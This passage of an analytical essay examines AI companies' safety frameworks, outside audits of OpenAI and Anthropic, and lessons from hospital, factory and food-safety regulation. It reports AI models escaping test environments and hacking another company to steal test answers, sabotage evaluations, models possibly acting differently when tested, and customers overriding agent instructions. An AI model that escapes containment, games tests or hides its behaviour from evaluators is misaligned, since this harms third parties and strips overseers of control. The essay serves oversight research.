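A more specific dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI was not certain the model had High capability, but applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule that out.

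The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, argued that the High designation also required safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

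OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability when it could not settle the question, but it assumed that the model fell short on autonomy when it could not settle that question either. Some of its own evidence weighed against the second assumption. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, used short tasks and found low rates of covert deception. The improved autonomy may also fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind. Still, these abilities are directly relevant to the safeguards that OpenAI decided it did not need.

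The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report for the release that depended on it. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the rule was already clear. In either case, a rule constrains a company much less if the company can decide what it means on launch day.

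### Whether earlier models had already reached Critical

The Hugging Face attack in July reopened the dispute, because the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that OpenAI's argument about autonomy no longer seemed to apply. He and other critics also argued that at least one of the models had reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt development several weeks before it announced its suspicion about Astra.

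The experts' case in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) is that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into another company to steal the answers to a test. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models had crossed its threshold. But he noted a possible defence, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

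The critics' case is weaker under the first condition for Critical than under the second. A break-in at one company cannot show that a model can defeat many well-defended critical systems. The second condition requires only that a model, given a high-level goal, carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. A model that hacks another company to pass a test seems to roughly fit that description, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or Hugging Face was well enough defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said that it was conducting a review. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that it had not put the earlier models in that category.

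Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. That seems right, because a threshold can't serve as a public commitment if outsiders who know roughly what a model did can't tell whether the model crossed it.

Regulators have been slower than the critics. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation under SB 53. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over concerns that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

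*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require monitoring and stronger security while models are still in training or testing. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the added cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. If every developer had to pay for such monitoring, a careful developer would be at less of a competitive disadvantage for doing it.

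### What METR found at Anthropic

These disputes are hard to settle from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has read unpublished material from Anthropic, including private versions of the Risk Reports that replaced much of the company's old pledge.

METR (2026) first reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

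Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was broader. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

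If today's risk is low because the models are not yet able to do great harm, the absence of catastrophes is little evidence that the policy's safeguards work, and it will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

The November reviews concerned one of Anthropic's thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, compares Anthropic's public and private accounts. In public, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It said that exceeding two seemed plausible, but it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

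The figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but no one can measure research progress that precisely, so it is more accurate to say that the company was at the threshold, give or take the error. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

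Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The sequence does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, but it shows that an outsider with access can challenge where a company places itself on its own scale, which readers of the public report could not have done.

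### The terms on which outsiders may look and publish

METR's access improved during the autumn. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

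Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR, though it let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research might do so. As a result, readers must trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says allows several interpretations.

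The latest arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reported that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

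Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

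The strongest objection is that these agreements give no one, including METR, the authority to stop a training run or a release. METR can only make a bad decision more embarrassing. Its criticisms of the Risk Reports show that social ties have not kept it from publishing unwelcome findings, though nobody can know what a more distant evaluator would have written.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that a model is "aligned enough" when nobody has agreed how to measure that. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. The heavy redactions about six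 weeks later showed how difficult this will be.

### What a causal test would need

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., early 2026) found too little evidence to conclude that frameworks reduce risk in practice. The Astra episode and METR's reviews came later and provide more evidence about what companies did, but they don't show what the companies would have done without their frameworks.

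The Astra pause is weak evidence that OpenAI takes its framework seriously, because a company that ignored its framework might also pause training out of alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a company that takes its framework seriously has a 95% chance of pausing some training, and a company that ignores its framework has a 70% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing the pause, put the chance that OpenAI takes its framework seriously at 58%. The extra monitoring that OpenAI imposed on Astra once it suspected Critical capability is much stronger evidence, because it closely matches the trigger written in the framework. If the corresponding probabilities are 90% and 20%, seeing this step alone raises the chance from 50% to 82%.

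Researchers could look for such conduct more systematically by comparing models just below and just above a threshold. If the framework matters, safeguards should increase sharply at the threshold, even though the models on either side are nearly equally dangerous. But this comparison works only if the company cannot choose which side a model falls on. A small change in method would have moved Anthropic's figure of 1.97 across the threshold, so an independent evaluator would have to make the measurement, using a method fixed in advance.

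Researchers could also compare companies that change their rules at different times. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026 while OpenAI kept its halt clause. This is almost a natural experiment, but both companies then had incidents of their own, and each had chosen its rules partly to fit how it already wanted to behave. A convincing comparison would need many more companies, a common measure of their models' capabilities and a record of safeguards before and after each change.

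The most practical test may be one run inside the companies. Before a team learns the result of a capability test, it could write down its planned launch date and safeguards, and what it would do if the framework did not exist. An embedded evaluator could keep that record sealed and later compare it with the actual decision. If the team had planned to release in June with the old filters, and a threshold result led to a September release with stronger ones, that would be good evidence that the framework changed the decision. Staff who knew about the exercise might write what they thought the evaluator wanted, so the evaluator would also need budgets, draft launch plans and minutes of meetings where people argued about the delay.

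## What other organisations show about written rules, audits and inspections

Nobody has run a test that could show whether a safety framework changes an AI company's decisions. Researchers in other fields have come closer to such a test. Hospitals, food processors and factories have worked under written procedures, certificates and inspections for decades, and in a couple of cases firms were chosen at random for a stricter check. Sociologists have also tried to explain why an organisation would adopt a rule and then not follow it.

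### Rules as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as written procedures, because laws, professions and public opinion expect them of a responsible organisation, rather than because they help to coordinate the work. An organisation that meets these expectations gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures work.

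General rules often fit particular jobs badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work, and measuring the results would mainly produce a record of failures. Organisations therefore tend to separate their formal rules from their daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a ritual, and data on results become hard to find. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement.

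Symbolic compliance can arise without anyone lying, even in a company whose staff care a great deal about safety. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and they often informally solve problems that the rules can't. Meyer and Rowan thought this might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules don't suit the task.

Decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. An education is much harder for a customer to inspect than a car, and AI safety resembles education in this respect. A programmer will notice within a day that a model writes poor code, but cannot see that its developer protects the weights poorly against theft. If the theory is right, companies should depart further from their safety rules than from their rules about product quality. But Meyer and Rowan offered propositions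 rather than measurements, and it is easy to explain any gap between written rules and practice as ceremony after the fact.

Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Employers therefore had to decide what compliance meant. In *Working law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman observes that virtually all American companies now have antidiscrimination policies, but women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. She also argued that courts came to accept the existence of such policies as evidence of compliance. In that case, the regulated companies had in effect decided what the law meant. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it explained, in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which models its own misalignment rule covered.

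Persistent inequality doesn't show that the policies did nothing. Inequality in pay and promotion might have been worse without them, and nearly every company now has a policy, so there are hardly any companies without one to compare against. Soon there will be hardly any frontier AI companies without a policy either.

Audits meant to fix this can suffer from the same problem. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that organisations have reshaped their work so that auditors can check it. If an audit of the retailer covers only the approvals of large refunds, managers will make sure the approvals are in order and may care less about whether anyone thought before approving. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) argued that auditing does not inherently harm an organisation's values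 and may add to them. Finding out whether it does requires measurement.

### When regulators let firms write the plan

Even so, there is a serious case for letting companies write their own rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a regulator can intervene. The regulator can tell firms which technology to use, set a limit on the harm they cause, or require them to study their own risks and write a plan for controlling them, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

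Prescribing a technology works well when firms are alike and their methods are stable, and limiting harm works well when the regulator can measure the harm cheaply. When neither condition holds, the firm usually knows far more than the regulator about what might go wrong, and requiring it to plan, known as management-based regulation, may be the best option left. Frontier AI fits this description closely because its methods change every few months and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. SB 53 is a form of management-based regulation.

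The argument holds only under demanding conditions. Coglianese and Lazer modelled a firm that first decides whether to study its risks and then whether to act on what it finds. In their example, the firm sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is therefore worth $100,000 to the firm, which will go ahead if the study costs less than that. They then add a regulator that enforces only the second step, and a further 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm will choose not to do it.

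This applies closely to if-then commitments. A company that must stop work if its tests reveal a dangerous capability has a reason to run fewer or weaker tests. The rule must therefore make the company test properly as well as stop when required, and an outsider must be able to judge whether it has done both. The expected penalty must also be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. A $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected cost of only $100,000.

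Sometimes requiring firms to write a plan is enough to change what they do. A Massachusetts law made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but didn't require them to carry the plans out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, presumably because planning had turned up ways to save money. The state reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law, so the planning requirement probably accounts for only part of the drop.

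### Food safety plans

The American food industry shows how hard the conditions are to meet. In the late 1990s, federal agencies began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this system, a processor must map its production, find the steps where it can remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each step, and record whether it stays within that limit.

The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year. Coglianese and Lazer report that in about half of these visits, the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with the rule.

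The Department of Agriculture had far more staff and kept inspectors permanently in meat and poultry plants. The inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not completed their hazard analysis. A plant can fully comply with an incomplete plan, and it has a reason to leave out any danger that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector would be unlikely to spot.

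Yet food seems to have become safer. The share of meat samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Incomplete plans may still have helped, but the department also tested meat for salmonella against set limits, which may explain much of the improvement. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

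### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The surgical safety checklist is a far more specific rule than a food safety plan. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, intended to improve communication in the operating team and make care more consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of it in hospitals in eight cities, one hospital in each, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. WHO's *Patient safety* puts the sample at 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from about 56 deaths to about 32.

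Those are striking results for one page of text. WHO estimated that using it worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

A much larger study followed in Ontario, where the province made hospitals report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, leaving a gap around the change. It covered more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals and adjusted for differences between the patients.

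| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures or patients, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, but three had significantly more.

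One explanation is that many surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. In an editorial on the study, summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape disputed such figures. The compliance figures that Urbach and colleagues cite also come from the first half of 2013, whereas the hospitals introduced their checklists between 2008 and 2010. Even if they are accurate, they do not show how often teams used the checklist in the months when the researchers were counting deaths.

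Alternatively, the checklist may never have been the main cause of the original improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes in the 2009 study improved even though teams did not complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the list or the accompanying change in culture caused the improvement. Urbach and colleagues found that only programmes with team training, or with a broader set of safety measures, had matched the original results. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used a special intervention or educational programme when they introduced the checklist, so some kinds of training were evidently not enough.

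The patients were different too. About 61% of the Ontario procedures did not involve a hospital stay, and a fifth were eye operations. Ontario's death rate was already lower before the checklist than the rate in the 2009 study's hospitals after it, so it had less room to fall. The difference in patients cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients started at 1.71%, close to the level in the 2009 study, and fell only to 1.58%.

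Finally, the first study may have exaggerated the benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, so any other improvement over the same period would have been credited to the checklist. Later results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. After one American programme in the review, infections from bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths did not change significantly.

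The Ontario checklist may have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the small observed fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which is a large benefit for the little effort of completing a form. But the data rule out anything like the halving of deaths that persuaded governments to require the checklist. Ontario had a specific rule and near-perfect reported compliance, but did not get the benefit that the trial hospitals had reported.

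### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, closely related to the standards that companies now use for managing AI. A certified firm must set environmental goals, write procedures, train its staff and audit itself, but the standard sets no limits on pollution.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Cleaner or better-run facilities may be more likely to seek a certificate. They tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections are less reliable than assigning certificates at random.

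An average can also hide large differences among certified firms. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that daily practice was often only loosely connected to the documented system, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found better environmental performance at certified facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly than at those that implemented it poorly. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how thoroughly a facility has implemented the standard.

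### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make certificates and reported compliance more reliable comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

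*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary audit system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but high enough to be believable.

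The auditors had little reason to be honest, since the plants chose and paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, which at most plants was less than a proper set of measurements would have cost. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
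- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors moving into it.

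Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

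Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began. The regulator's willingness to act also mattered. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. If it had never punished anyone, more honest reports might have changed nothing in the factories.

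The audit arrangements at frontier AI companies look more like the old Gujarat system than the new one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that assess them, including the embedded assessors who arrived this autumn, and decide how much the assessors may see. This doesn't mean that the assessors shade their findings, but the Gujarat auditors weren't unusually dishonest people either, and some of the same audit firms reported much more honestly when the terms of their work changed.

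### Random safety inspections in California

Government inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for their pay. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this random selection to measure the effect of an inspection. It compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't.

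Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspections fairly clearly reduced injury rates, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

This effect is modest compared with the original checklist results, but it is much more believable because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random and the study measured injuries rather than paperwork. The inspected and uninspected workplaces were subject to the same written rules, so the difference came from inspections backed by the power to impose penalties.

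### Codes of ethics and AI policies at work

Most organisations that use AI have no equivalent of a regulator's inspectors. They rely on employees to remember a policy and perhaps some training.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written code by itself changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. Some participants were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and the rest served as a control group. The code had no observable effect on their answers.

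The experiment fairly tests the effect of handing people a document, but it does not test everything a code might do. Participants answered questions about imaginary cases, with no colleagues to consult and no penalty for a bad choice. A code might still help a worried engineer object in a meeting, or give an employer grounds to discipline someone. With 168 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

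Surveys suggest that many employees break company rules on AI or have none to follow. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools. Some 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own, and 66% had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy. Only 40% said that their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

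KPMG sells advice on this problem, though the university led the research. The real figures may be higher, since people may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules. The survey is good evidence that employees often don't follow the rules, but it can't show whether the rules reduce harm, because some violations may have been harmless and some rules foolish. If a company bans a useful tool and offers no alternative, its staff may mainly learn to hide their use of it, and the company would then know less about its own risks than it would without a ban.

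### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies fairly directly to ordinary organisations. The retailer's refunds are as easy to recheck as a factory's emissions. It could ask someone outside the customer service department to re-examine a random 200 of the week's 10,000 refund decisions, without telling anyone which ones. At three minutes each, this would take ten hours. If the agent's true error rate were 2%, the sample would contain at least one error 98% of the time, so regular reports of no errors from the department would be a reason to investigate. The checker should not report to the director who approved the agent, for the same reason that a Gujarat plant should not choose its auditor.

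The lesson about incentives also seems to hold for frontier companies. A government or an industry fund could pay the evaluators and assign them to companies at random, and a second team could repeat a random share of their tests. This could be done without first solving the science of AI safety, but it would require more than a handful of qualified evaluators, since random assignment achieves little with only two or three to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

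The measurements themselves transfer much less well to AI. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, and everybody agreed on what the number meant. No comparable instrument measures a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Two evaluators who disagree about that tendency may both be competent and honest, so paying them for agreement could reward them for copying each other's mistakes.

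The California study could detect an effect because injuries are common. AI disasters are too rare for this kind of study, but researchers could measure whether random inspections reduce more frequent failures, such as AI agents getting out of test environments or staff skipping required reviews.

Surprise inspections may also work less well for AI models than for factories. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant's managers could run the filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced visits largely solve that problem at a factory, but an AI model may itself be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

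## Whether AI agents follow written rules

A surgeon or a plant manager can understand a rule, agree with it, and worry about losing their job for breaking it. The threat of job loss doesn't apply to the AI agent that has to follow the retailer's returns policy. How well the agent follows the policy depends partly on how it is implemented. The retailer can put the text in the agent's instructions, the model's developer can train the model to behave in certain ways, or separate software can permit or refuse each action.

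### Instructions, training and software checks

Instructions are the easiest method to use. The model receives them before it deals with a customer, and the retailer can change them in a minute. They can express almost any rule, including "make an exception if the customer has a good reason". But they only make violations less likely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that text in a customer's message may lead the agent to override them.

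Training puts the desired behaviour into the model, so it applies even when nobody has written an instruction. The retailer usually can't train the model and has to buy whatever its supplier has trained. Training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI's Astra, for example, still failed to refuse about one in twelve evasive cyber requests. Nobody can read a learned rule directly from the model, so the developer has to infer it from tests, and the model may behave differently in situations unlike those in its training.

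A software check is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. If the agent proposes a $260 refund, the check compares the amount with the $200 limit and blocks the payment. A persuasive customer can't change this result, because the check never reads the conversation. Of the three methods, only this one can guarantee that an agent follows a rule, and only if every payment passes through the check, the coded limit is correct, and the facts the program relies on are right.

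Oswal and Cadeddu argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that checks inside an agent's program are the weakest kind, partly because the same team changes the checks and the program under the same pressure. They also note that giving an agent access to a payment system doesn't determine which payments it may make, since the rule usually depends on the amount or the recipient. Both work for a company that builds such controls, and they report no measured results.

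The industry has largely accepted the case for outside checks. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites products from Microsoft and Cisco that enforce policy when an agent acts. It also cites American and allied cybersecurity agencies, which recommend checking every action rather than only the agent when it starts. However, outside checks add a new point of failure. If the checking program crashes, the retailer must either stop all refunds or let the agent work unchecked.

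### How often agents follow a company's policy

Many companies still rely on instructions to agents for most of their rules, so it matters how often agents obey them. Yao and colleagues published an early benchmark for this, tau-bench, in 2024. It gives an agent a customer-service job and a written policy, with rules on refunds and change fees, for example. A second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The agent succeeds at a task if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain the required information.

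Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, a measure of consistency that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the probability that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

When customers want to break a rule, the chance that an agent follows it on every attempt is often more relevant than its success rate on a single attempt. A customer who is rightly refused can open a new chat and try again. If the agent refuses a forbidden refund in 90% of attempts, a customer who tries eight times has a 57% chance of getting it.

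The calculation assumes that every task is equally difficult. Suppose instead that an agent always handles 90% of tasks correctly and always fails the other 10%. Its average would also be 90%, and so would its pass^8. This agent is much easier to govern, because one round of testing exposes its failures and the retailer can send those cases to an employee. An agent that fails at random may break a rule in a case that it previously handled correctly.

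A successor, tau2-bench (2025), added telecom support, where the customer has to carry out some steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides its tasks into requests the agent must refuse and changes it must make correctly. A fair test needs both, because an agent that refused every request would pass a test containing only requests it must refuse.

By March 2026, frontier models routinely passed more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try, according to Sierra, which maintains the benchmark. Sierra's newer tau-Knowledge test is more like real work because the agent has to find the rules that apply, which are scattered across a company's internal documents. When the test was released, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and 9.3% in all four of its attempts. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, because the best first-try rate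 was still about 40% when the testers handed over the relevant documents.

GPT-5.2 could do a small group of tasks fairly reliably and hardly ever managed most of the others. Its first-try success rate was 25.5%, so if every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^4, the rate of succeeding on all four attempts, would have been 0.4%. The actual figure was more than twenty times higher. Scores have moved since March, and GPT-5.2 is now several generations old, so the results are limited evidence of what the best agents can do today. They are better evidence of how much harder a realistic set of company documents is than a tidy policy.

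### Right result, wrong procedure

Checking only the final database can miss broken rules. Suppose a customer phones her bank about a payment she never made, and the bank wants her to confirm the complaint in writing. A US regulation requires the bank to tell her this during the call and give her the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but doesn't tell her leaves the same record as one that does both.

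In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the result and the procedure separately. They wrote 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and turned the regulations into 53 rules that a grader could check against the record of each conversation. Seven models attempted every task, for 840 runs in all. The models reached the right result in 69.3% of the runs, but reached it by a compliant procedure in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

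A manager who looked only at results would also have trouble choosing the more compliant model. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right result in 77.5% of tasks, but GLM-5.1 also followed the procedure in 21.7% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

The 13.8% should be interpreted carefully because one failed item, however minor, failed a whole run, and a language model judged many of the items. Yu and colleagues had an expert review 120 of the records. The published accuracy figures imply that the judge approved 33 of them and the expert only 27, so the low score probably isn't due to an overly harsh judge. But they had used the same records to refine the judge, and their experts were software engineers rather than lawyers. They also didn't test the newest frontier models, which may do better. Still, the gap between results and procedure is probably too large for these limitations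 to explain fully in the models they tested.

### What Mythos 5 did with a prohibition

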